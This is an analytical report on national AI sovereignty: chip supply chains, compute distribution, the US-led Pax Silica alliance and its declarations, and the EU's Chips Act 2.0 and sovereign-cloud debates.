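# National AI sovereignty and rival chip alliances: conflict, duplication, races and proposals for coordination

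## AI chips, computing power and what governments mean by sovereignty

AI sovereignty is the degree to which a country or region can obtain, run and control the AI it depends on without another state's permission. Governments pursue it mostly through hardware, because the most capable AI models need huge numbers of specialised chips that very few companies can make. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding alliance of states along the chip supply chain. The European Union is writing sovereignty rules for chips and cloud computing, the United Kingdom has promised to buy chips that do not yet exist, and China is trying to rely on its own industry. These programmes affect one another. A subsidy in one country can draw a factory away from another, and an export rule made in Washington can limit what a laboratory in Beijing can train. Officials and researchers disagree about how much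 governments lose by acting separately and whether they could do better by agreement.

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built to train or run AI models. Other chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Both use compute, the computing power available for AI.

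### From refined minerals to a data centre

Making an Nvidia B300, a recent chip, requires suppliers in at least half a dozen economies. The supply chain begins with refined minerals, where China dominates. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, puts China's share at 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and almost 90% of its refining. The refining share matters more because ore mined elsewhere is often still processed in China. Rare earths are an imperfect guide to chips, since in this account they are used mainly in high-performance magnets. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium directly, and in 2023 China placed export controls on both metals, so sellers need a government licence to send them abroad. Japan leads in the ultra-pure materials that chip factories consume.

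Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and owns no factory. Like other chip designers, it depends on design software from a few suppliers, chiefly the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and Germany's Siemens. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and for over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google came second, mostly with chips for its own data centres. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, had roughly 6% of the chips in 2025.

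A factory then prints the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to draw features smaller than a virus. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes them. MacroPolo, a think tank on China's economy, estimates that one machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build.

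Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. It makes them mainly in Taiwan, though it is investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four American companies' AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity for processors in 2024 and 2025. When the companies needed more capacity, they could outbid the makers of phones and laptops. They will have less room to do this as the next generation of AI chips moves to newer production lines.

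The memory that AI chips need is in short supply. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about double what the earlier H200 had, and by the end of 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs. The four American designers took nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of that year. All three makers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

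Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Chip companies used to treat it as a minor task, but where a chip can be finished now depends on it. Drawing on a CNBC report, the Chilean newspaper La Tercera reported in *Por qué los chips para IA fabricados en EE.UU. deben viajar* that TSMC did all of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, so chips from its new Arizona plant had to cross the Pacific before anyone could use them. TSMC has announced two packaging plants near its Arizona factories, and Intel already does some advanced packaging in New Mexico and Oregon. Until the TSMC plants open, the Arizona factory gives the United States one stage of production but not a domestic supply of TSMC's finished AI chips.

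After packaging, manufacturers mount the chips in servers and the servers in data-centre racks, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The last constraint is electricity. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

Analysts call a stage of this chain a chokepoint when so few suppliers control it that one of them, or its government, can stop the rest of the chain. The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points in the chain where a single region holds over 65% of the world market. That count is generous, because a 65% share gives a government leverage only if other suppliers cannot expand and buyers cannot substitute. This is clearly true of EUV machines but much less clearly true of final testing, for example. The stage with the tightest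 supply also changes over time. It was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory took its place within the year.

The chain is also much longer than this route suggests. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides it into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to networking equipment, and compares that map with 117 policy documents. A third of the elements appear in none of the documents, while about a third of all mentions concern just four elements, among them public subsidy and the rules for hosting data. These counts measure policy attention rather than industrial strength, but they suggest that governments plan mostly around the most visible parts of the chain.

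### Who has the compute

Chips differ so much in computing power that simply counting them is misleading. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

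The newest figures by country come from customs records and production data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's yearly numbers, shows the American share rising from 60% to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips over the whole period but less than 10% of the compute, because its chips are weaker.

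Those figures describe where the hardware is, not who owns or uses it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share is close to the American share by location only by coincidence, since the five companies run data centres in many countries and other American firms own chips too. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the compute they train on and rent the rest from cloud companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also cautions that the locations on its map do not show who uses the machines.

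A research team at Oxford instead counted the cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres) where customers can rent AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 regions had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had facilities for training models. American companies operated 87 of the AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, which adds that more than 150 countries have virtually no such compute. China looks far stronger by this count, with 30% of the AI regions, than in the estimates of compute. The two results are compatible because the Oxford team worked from the customer websites of nine large cloud providers and gave a small cluster the same weight as an enormous one.

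China's total computing power is the least certain number in the field. In April 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents using two independent methods, adding up every known source of chips and working back from what Chinese models must need. ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within a factor of ten. One reason is smuggling, which Epoch AI estimates brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The middle of that range would be about a third of all the compute China had. Even by the high estimates, China has far less computing power than the United States.

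### Sovereignty as a matter of degree

No government covered here has everything it needs. The United States depends on Taiwan for fabrication, and China depends on foreign memory and machinery. Complete self-sufficiency would be extremely expensive even for these two. For most nations it is economically and technologically out of reach, according to *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It therefore makes more sense to treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and to assess it separately for each thing a country needs.

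Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, divide AI sovereignty into four parts: data, compute, models and norms. Data covers who collects, stores and uses the information that trains a model. Compute covers chips, servers and cloud facilities. Models covers control over the AI systems themselves, including later updates, which can bring back a foreign dependency that a government thought it had removed. Norms covers the rules, languages and values that the systems follow. A country can be strong in one part and weak in another. They find India well placed in data, compute and norms but weak in models.

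They also put the idea into a formula. Each part gets a score between 0 and 1, and sovereignty is the weighted sum

S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

where D, C, M and N stand for data, compute, models and norms, and the weights, which add up to 1, express what a government cares about. Spending raises each score, but by less and less. The model score M also contains a term θ·D·C, where θ measures how far data and compute reinforce each other. Because the two are multiplied, a government that pours money into data while its compute stays near zero gains almost no control over models from doing so.

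Openness to foreign technology, O, runs from 0 (isolation) to 1. Its benefits grow as g·ln(1 + kO), quickly at first and then slowly, while the risk of exposure grows in a straight line, as pO. If α is the weight a government puts on sovereignty as against openness, and λ its sensitivity to risk, the best level of openness is the point where one more step brings as much risk as benefit:

O* = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

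provided the answer falls between 0 and 1. A more fearful government should be less open, and total isolation is right only when the risks are large relative to the gains. That is sensible as far as it goes. But in this model a government's spending on compute buys the same amount however closed the country is, and for a country that imports all its chips this cannot be right. Closing the border would cost such a country much of the compute it was trying to secure. Nor has anyone measured g, p or λ, so the formula helps to order the argument and cannot settle it.

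"Sovereignty" also covers three things that a government might want from any of the four parts. It might want to own the hardware. It might want legal control, meaning that its own courts and regulators can tell the operator what to do. It might also want assured access, meaning confidence that it can keep using the hardware and replace it when it ages. Political speeches tend not to distinguish between these. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes European "sovereign cloud" projects that aim to keep data inside the EU, and a Canadian strategy that presents domestic infrastructure as the way to stay competitive and independent. Keeping data at home is a weak form of control, since a foreign company may still store, manage and process it.

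Each of the three can exist without the others. Chinese investors own data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, but the Elcano Royal Institute notes that the foreign jurisdiction kept those centres from handling sensitive data or military work. The owners had the hardware but lacked legal control. By contrast, a state that hosts an American company's data centre has legal authority over the building and its staff without owning any of it. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, examines how far such hosting lets a state govern AI.

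Renting computing power gives access without ownership or control, and that access can end abruptly. About a fifth of China's compute is in data centres abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that rents Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. If the department enforces the rule, the US government will be deciding who may use machines in Southeast Asia, and neither the host country nor the renter can easily prevent that.

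Hardware also ages. Epoch AI found that the median leading chip trained its last frontier model 3.9 years after its release. A government that buys chips therefore gets a few years of competitive training capacity, after which it needs the supplier and the supplier's government to be willing to sell to it again. This is why *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, considers who supplies the chips as well as where a country's compute is located and the nationality of the data centres' owners. Chip supply is the third level of their analysis, as the Daily Planet essay on their work summarises it. At that level, most of the world depends on Nvidia and TSMC, regardless of where the data centres are or who owns them.

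*Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, disputes some writers' conclusion that a country without much hardware should concentrate on rules. It argues that whoever controls the underlying compute can ignore such rules exactly when they matter most. It recommends a modest amount of compute, pooled among several countries, as a fallback that makes dependence reversible. How much would be enough is an empirical question that depends on which uses a government could not bear to lose.

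### Policy measures and the cost of acting separately

Governments can support the supply side of the market or the demand side. Supply-side measures increase or protect the capacity to produce. Germany offered Intel more than €10 billion towards a chip factory, which Intel did not build. Demand-side measures give buyers money or a reason to buy. India's national AI programme, an example cited by the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, gives users vouchers that help them pay for compute from existing commercial providers. Britain's promise to buy future chips is also a demand-side measure. The two kinds can serve different forms of sovereignty. A factory may bring ownership and control, but only after many years. A voucher gives users access to compute this year, though it may well be spent on American chips.

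When many governments do these things at once, their choices may not fit together. Coordination cost is what they lose or spend for that reason, including the effort of making the choices fit. It takes three forms:

- **Conflicting rules.** A company cannot obey two governments at once, or can do so only by running separate products and procedures for each.
- **Duplicated capacity.** Several governments pay for plants or data centres that do the same job, and end up with more than they would jointly have chosen.
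- **Races.** Each government spends more or moves faster because the others do, although all of them would prefer a slower pace if they could trust the rest to keep to it.

Measuring any of these requires comparing the actual outcome with what the same governments could achieve by agreement. They would still have their own interests and suspicions of one another, so the agreement must be one that each would sign and keep. Comparing the outcome with what an ideal planner who trusts everybody would achieve would make almost every national programme look wasteful.

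The case for sharing a plant depends on how much each government values having one at home. Suppose, hypothetically, that two governments each build a packaging plant for $10 billion, when one plant in a third country could serve both for $12 billion, plus $1 billion to negotiate and police the arrangement. Building separately costs $7 billion more but gives each government the security of a domestic plant. If that security is worth $2 billion to each, or $4 billion in total, building separately still wastes $3 billion. If it is worth $5 billion to each, the total of $10 billion exceeds the extra cost, and building two plants is the better choice.

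Published claims about the losses from poor coordination seldom compare what governments built separately with what they could have built under a common plan that all of them were willing to sign. The Elcano Royal Institute, for example, argues that running 27 separate industrial policies directly harms Europe. It reports that the EU's 2023 Chips Act mobilised more than €43 billion, but that member states spent most of their effort on national projects and total investment came to barely €80 billion. It also reports that each public euro attracted far less private money than in the United States or Japan. The loss of bargaining power it describes is plausible, but the United States and Japan differ from Europe in much more than unity, beginning with the chip companies they already had. The institute does not estimate what the 27 governments could have built under a plan they would all have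 signed.

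## The case for a supply alliance led by the United States

The US government wants to divide the work of AI production among countries that trust one another. Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, launched this effort, called Pax Silica, in December 2025 and has made most of the public case for it. He argues that no country, including the United States, holds every stage of the AI supply chain, so none can secure it alone. A group of countries that each lead in one stage could cover most of the chain without any of them having to build it all.

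Each partner should bring something the others lack. Speaking in January 2026 at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Helberg cited Singapore, which makes about 10% of the world's semiconductors and has more sophisticated port systems than the United States. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, produce about half of the silicon wafers for advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. When Norway joined the US-led Pax Silica initiative, Helberg pointed to the country's critical minerals and its sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, according to GovConExec's *Norway Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative*.

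The urgency comes from dependence on China. In CSIS's *Fireside Discussion with Jacob Helberg, Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (2026), Helberg said that one country makes 85% of the world's smartphones, over half of its legacy chips (made with older methods) and at least 90% of its refined minerals. At Hudson, he said that rivals were using dependency "as a leash". According to the CSIS discussion, after China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, American carmakers had about two weeks before production of the Ford Explorer stopped.

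Helberg argues that dumping, which means selling abroad below cost to drive out rivals, has kept competition from fixing this, even though customers of a dominant supplier have good reason to pay for a second one. Builders and lenders both know that Chinese producers may cut their prices as soon as a refinery opens outside China. Members of an alliance can act together against dumped goods, and their manufacturers can sign offtake agreements, which are contracts to buy a mine's or refinery's output in advance. Helberg also raised the idea of caps on dependence that would tighten over time. The need to counter dumping is the strongest part of the case for an alliance, because a country acting alone might only divert the cheap goods to its allies, and might have too few manufacturers to keep a new refinery in business.

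The alliance's size matters for the same reason. Helberg said the members had roughly 76% of the world's chipmaking capacity, but he hedged the figure and did not say whether it included Taiwan, which has not signed. The figure is also hard to reconcile with his claim about legacy chips. If the members held 76% of all capacity, China could hold at most 24%, so it could make over half of all legacy chips only if those chips took up less than half of the world's capacity.

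### What the signatories promised

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on December 12, 2025. Australia's Department of Industry published the full text as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The signatories declare a shared vision of closer partnership on investment security, infrastructure and incentives. They encourage joint work on every layer of the technology "stack", from energy and minerals through chips and data centres to AI models and applications. They agree that economic security requires reducing excessive dependencies, and say they "will endeavor to provide access" to the whole stack for trusted partners. They also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices such as dumping.

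This wording leaves nearly everything to each government's judgement. No signatory promises money or a quantity of chips, or sets a deadline for anything. The Declaration creates no secretariat, no way of settling disputes and no penalty for members that do nothing. On sensitive technology, the governments recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", so each keeps its own export controls. The text never mentions China. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* concludes that the Declaration does not appear to be binding in the way a treaty is, and calls it an expression of serious intent.

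Supporters see the alliance's loose structure as an advantage. Helberg told the Hudson audience that he wanted projects to start as pilots between two or a few members, because not every country has every capability, and then to expand the ones that worked. Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* likewise defends a hub-and-spoke design in which the United States makes separate agreements to draw on each partner's strengths. A binding treaty would have taken much longer to negotiate, and membership, which more than tripled in eight months, could hardly have grown that fast under one. The drawback is that a government's signature is weak evidence of what it will do.

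### Who has signed, and which document

| Date | New signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| March 2026 | Sweden | 11 |
| April 2026 | Finland, Philippines | 13 |
| May 2026 | Norway | 14 |
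| June 2026 | European Union, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama and one more country | 24 |
| July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

The total of 25 matches the August count in ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) and Bean's figure of 24 countries plus the European Union. Gabriela's *Pax Silica’s Cookie-Crumb Investments Will Not Feed the Philippines* (2026), a critical account, also counts the EU and nine countries as joining in June. It is unclear which country was the ninth. El Salvador, Paraguay and Portugal each appear on at least one list of members, and counting all three would bring the total to 27. Lithuania may join next, as the Office of the Government of Lithuania put a proposal to join before ministers on August 28 in *Dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis kritinių mineralų ir retųjų žemės elementų* (2026).

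Sources disagree most about the Netherlands and Greece. The American launch announcement, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, listed the Netherlands and the UAE among the alliance's first signatories. But the South Korean broadcaster KBS World reported at the time that both attended without signing, and Australia's official list omits them. The Netherlands signed six months later, according to the Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026). That notice evidently misstates the month as July, since the government published it on June 24.

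Greece signed on to Pax Silica on June 23, To Vima reported, but the Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* has Greece in a list of 15 members that did not yet include the other June signatories. This is probably because Greece had signed a separate economic security declaration with the United States in November 2025, which Naftemporiki's *Greece joins Pax Silica initiative on AI, semiconductors and critical minerals* describes as a basis for Pax Silica.

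Taiwan is not a signatory, but its representative office in Washington endorsed the alliance in a joint statement with the body that handles US relations with Taiwan.

A second document, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, has caused more confusion. Signing it does not make a government a member of Pax Silica. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that 35 countries and regions signed it at the alliance's summit in Washington on June 25 and 26, 2026. By Gabriela's count, 23 of the 35 had also signed the Declaration and 12, including Bahrain and Estonia, had not. *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), from Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the country as an observer that signed the AI declaration.

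The Declaration is mainly about supply, while the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, begins with regulation. Its signatories support rules that promote innovation and investment. They also plan joint research on energy, minerals and semiconductors, and will explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack". A government could easily want to sign only one of the two.

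### Money, shipping and industrial sites

Helberg prefers to use small amounts of public money to attract much larger private investment. In early 2026 the United States announced plans to put $250 million into an investor consortium for energy and critical minerals. Bean names SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE as the proposed investors. The American contribution is less than the price of two of ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so the plan depends almost entirely on what the other investors add.

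Jeremy Lewin, who oversees foreign assistance at the State Department, explained how such money might work in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*. The government can pay to prepare a site, which leaves investors less to finance. Suppose a refinery costs $1 billion and earns $80 million a year. Private investors who pay for all of it earn 8% a year. If the government pays $200 million for roads, power lines and groundwork, the investors put in $800 million and earn 10%, which may be enough to persuade them to invest. Lewin added that the department can take more risk than the government's development bank because it does not seek a conventional financial return. But a subsidy can go to a project that investors would have financed anyway, and outsiders rarely find out when this has happened.

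Pax Pass, a project for ports and customs, will start in Panama because of the canal. According to Bean, its second phase would extend to India, parts of Latin America and countries outside the alliance such as Indonesia. The State Department's call for applicants describes a "Silicon Highway" of digital and physical compliance. Bean expects real-time shipment data to save time and help officials enforce export controls on minerals and AI chips. These two uses may conflict, since a port operator that wants faster customs clearance may not want to report its customers' cargo to Washington.

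The third instrument is the industrial hub. In April 2026 the United States signed an agreement with the Philippines on a 4,000-acre site at New Clark City, in a development zone called the Luzon Economic Corridor. Helberg said the two governments would begin exploring an industrial park there to supply inputs that American companies need. Bean lists mineral processing, chip packaging and other manufacturing among its possible uses. The two governments later disagreed in public about whose law would apply on the site. (Bean gives its size as 40,000 acres and the funding request for Pax Pass as $50 billion. The first figure is ten times Helberg's and the second is 200 times the proposed fund, so both look like misprints.)

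The alliance also has a training programme with Stanford University, the Foundry School Initiative. Bean supports the alliance but found few tangible outcomes after the June summit. He wanted the alliance to announce specific investments, purchase agreements for minerals and construction starts by its first anniversary, in December 2026.

### The San Francisco Declaration

In January, Helberg had told the Hudson audience that members first needed to agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. He argued that countries that join their supply chains together should not discover that a foreign military owns a partner's biggest port. On November 15, 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which was meant to supply those definitions. The signatories were the first ten countries to join Pax Silica: Australia,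 India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed.

Tulsa Today reprinted the State Department's release with the full text. It protects two categories:

- **Sensitive technologies** include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, along with the means of producing them. A technology qualifies if hostile actors who obtained it would gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants. It also qualifies if unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to their economic or national security.
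- **Critical infrastructure** covers the physical and digital systems on which AI supply chains depend, such as ports, communications and energy networks, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The test is whether disruption, hostile control or exposure of the data passing through them would cause significant harm.

The San Francisco Declaration uses "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence". The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that the Trump White House requires the government to use the term. According to a footnote in the declaration, the term means AI for some participants, so the text does not define a new class of machine.

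The definitions are based on consequences and do not list products. They will therefore still apply when today's chips are obsolete, but they leave the hard decisions for later. The signatories do not name the hostile actors. Two signatories could accept every word and still disagree about whether a Chinese company may run a container terminal or buy a particular machine tool. Export controls work only when officials can look up whether an item needs a licence, and they cannot do that with the San Francisco text.

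The signatories leave the next steps to working groups, of which the State Department has proposed five. They would cover:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation across the supply chain
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The State Department's release does not explain what a safe harbor would be. Any details of the protections will probably come from these groups.

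### Why the United States wants others to use its technology

The American plan is to export technology as well as protect it. In July 2025, President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order to help companies sell AI abroad as a complete package. A group of firms offers a buyer chips and servers, data storage and networking, models, security measures and applications. The Commerce Department selects packages, and federal agencies can then support them with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. Helberg has called the program the country's "signature AI diplomacy initiative", Lokmat Times reported.

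Helberg argues that the United States can protect its technological lead by selling the technology, because it has to win market share as well as invent. He compares AI to an app store, where the best one to own is the one with the most apps. On this reasoning, developers write software for the chips and models that most people use, and new users then choose the systems with the most software. A hospital or ministry that has built its work around one company's models would have to rewrite programs and retrain staff to switch. If this is right, early sales lead to later ones, and a slightly better product that arrives late may find few buyers.

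Lewin argues that the United States lost the race to build 4G and 5G networks to Chinese companies, especially in developing countries, and should not repeat the mistake with AI. The comparison is only partly apt, because much of a mobile network is equipment that stays in place for many years, whereas many users of AI models can switch suppliers by changing a few lines of code. Lock-in is more likely for chips and data centres than for models.

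Helberg accepts that sharing a technology more widely shrinks its owner's edge and creates more chances for it to leak to a rival. He still wants large exports, but with strict safeguards, and describes his attitude to partners as trust but verify. He would not rule out countries for having done business with China in the past, because he thinks the United States would quickly run out of friends.

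### Whether members exchange one dependence for another

Wide adoption is valuable to Washington because it is hard to switch away afterward, but this also worries the buyers. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that the alliance's investment, insurance and finance operate under political, monetary and regulatory rules that the United States defines. A country might then escape Chinese control over its minerals but need American permission for its computing power.

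Helberg's own remarks partly support the objection. At Hudson he said that the United States was involved in everything the alliance did, that its partners wanted it to lead, and that most of the supply chain's final customers were American companies. He also called tariffs probably the country's biggest source of leverage. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that some Indian observers have described Pax Silica as a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints. The United States could use such power against members as well as outsiders. The day after the San Francisco signing, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies.

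Defenders of the alliance reply first that countries cannot be completely independent. Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, argues in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* that countries build real technological sovereignty through "Collaborative Sovereignty and deep alliances" rather than in isolation. Helberg similarly contrasts "innovation sovereignty" with the "digital sovereignty" that some international forums promote. According to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*, he believes the second risks "synchronized mediocrity". On this view, a country that builds its own inferior version of everything controls technology that nobody wants to use. The European Commission has been less willing to choose between the two, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica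 declaration* (2026) presents signing as a contribution to Europe's own technological sovereignty.

Supporters of the alliance can also point out that the dependence runs both ways. American companies cannot make advanced AI chips without ASML's machines, South Korean memory and Japanese wafers. If Washington cut off the Netherlands, South Korea or Japan, it would hurt its own industry, so each of them has something to bargain with. Membership also does not require a break with China. Helberg said at CSIS that he understood many partners have relationships with Beijing, and that he was concerned with keeping supply routes out of the hands of a foreign military. New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* reported that in another speech he promised to outcompete coercive systems "without becoming them".

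The strength of this reply depends on what a member produces. It is convincing for the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which would have leverage over the United States with or without Pax Silica. It is much weaker for Costa Rica or Greece, which control no comparable stage of chipmaking. It is weakest for a country that buys a complete American package, which would need American chips, updates and export licences and have little to withhold in return. The independence of these members would depend on the United States choosing not to use its leverage. Nothing in Pax Silica or the San Francisco text forbids one member to cut off another. The Pax Silica signatories undertook only to try to provide access to technology, and the San Francisco text is about threats from hostile outsiders.

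## The case for European control of chips and cloud computing

Advocates of European sovereignty do not want hospitals, courts and armies to rely on American restraint. A government can give orders to any company under its jurisdiction, wherever the company's customers are, and advocates argue that it may do so at the expense of allies as well as rivals. Customers who lose a service overnight cannot build a replacement in time, so a region that rents its computing power, on this view, needs some capacity under its own law before a crisis begins. The risk to allies was the easiest part of the argument to doubt until June 2026, when an American order cut off users in Britain and elsewhere.

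### How British firms lost two AI models

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The department was apparently worried about hacking. Anthropic had reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

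According to Hazell's *UK Sovereign AI* (2026), the models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched days earlier. They also disappeared from the large cloud services, including Amazon's, and were still unavailable when Hazell wrote. Anthropic objected that the government had given it little detail, and said it had seen no evidence of a serious flaw. British firms had already begun building on one of the models. Hazell concluded that if a country rents its AI from abroad, "someone else holds the off switch". Hazell, who works for the Bristol centre that runs the British public supercomputer Isambard-AI, presents such machines as part of the solution.

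The episode is good evidence that Washington will restrict its allies' access to AI. It is weaker evidence for building data centres, because British firms lost access to models but kept their computing power. A data centre in Bristol or Berlin could not have kept Fable 5 running, because customers use the model through Anthropic or a cloud company and never hold a copy. Domestic computing power would have let British firms switch to a model trained at home or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

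How much they would lose by switching depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski report tests that British and American government institutes published in July 2026, in which AI models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had access to their full ability. A defender who needed a model to find weaknesses would still have noticed the difference. The fallback also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models, although nobody can switch off a copy that a user has already downloaded.

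Woodward and Rogoyski therefore support only part of the sovereignty programme. They think very few states can keep up with the two countries that control about 90% of the computing power, because the cost of training the most advanced models rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They recommend that smaller states control the machines they run models on, negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool capacity with their neighbours. On this view, Europe can realistically aim to keep its services running during a cut-off, though with weaker models.

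### Chips Act 2.0

On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed two laws to reduce the EU's dependence on other countries, in the same month that the EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration. One of them, the *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), would replace the Chips Act of 2023, which aimed to raise the EU's share of world semiconductor production to 20% by 2030. The Commission puts that share below 10%. This figure counts only the revenues of companies with headquarters in the EU, so it excludes a foreign company's factory in Germany or Ireland. For the most advanced chips, including AI chips, the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia.

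The Commission also cites the Nexperia case of 2025, which involved much simpler chips. The Dutch government invoked emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plant. European carmakers ran short of cheap parts. The case suggests that a region can be vulnerable even when a chipmaker is based there, if one stage of production is elsewhere.

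The proposal keeps the first act's three pillars. Pillar I pays for research, chip design and pilot lines, which are small factories for testing new methods. Pillar II supports commercial production, and Pillar III deals with monitoring and crises. Under the first act, companies and governments committed more than €52 billion to production facilities. The Commission now wants to turn pilot lines into commercial plants faster, and it would give top priority to a factory that combines leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging. Pilot production there could begin between 2030 and 2033.

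The main change is the attention to customers. The first act mostly subsidised supply, but a company will not build a factory unless it is confident of selling the chips. Intel did not build a factory in Germany despite the offer of a subsidy. The Commission now hopes to create early orders through public purchasing, joint work between chip designers and industrial users, and new data centres that could use European chips. Euronews (2026), reporting on a draft, described the aim as combining demand from many small markets until European production becomes commercially viable.

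The proposed purchasing rules would let public buyers weigh security of supply alongside price when they buy equipment containing chips for essential services or critical infrastructure. Some accounts describe this as a duty, but the Commission's memorandum uses the word "may", and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted proposal for Chips Act 2.0 including public procurement access* (2026) likewise describes it as optional. A hospital or a railway could pay more for a secure supply, but a buyer with a tight budget could still choose the cheapest chip.

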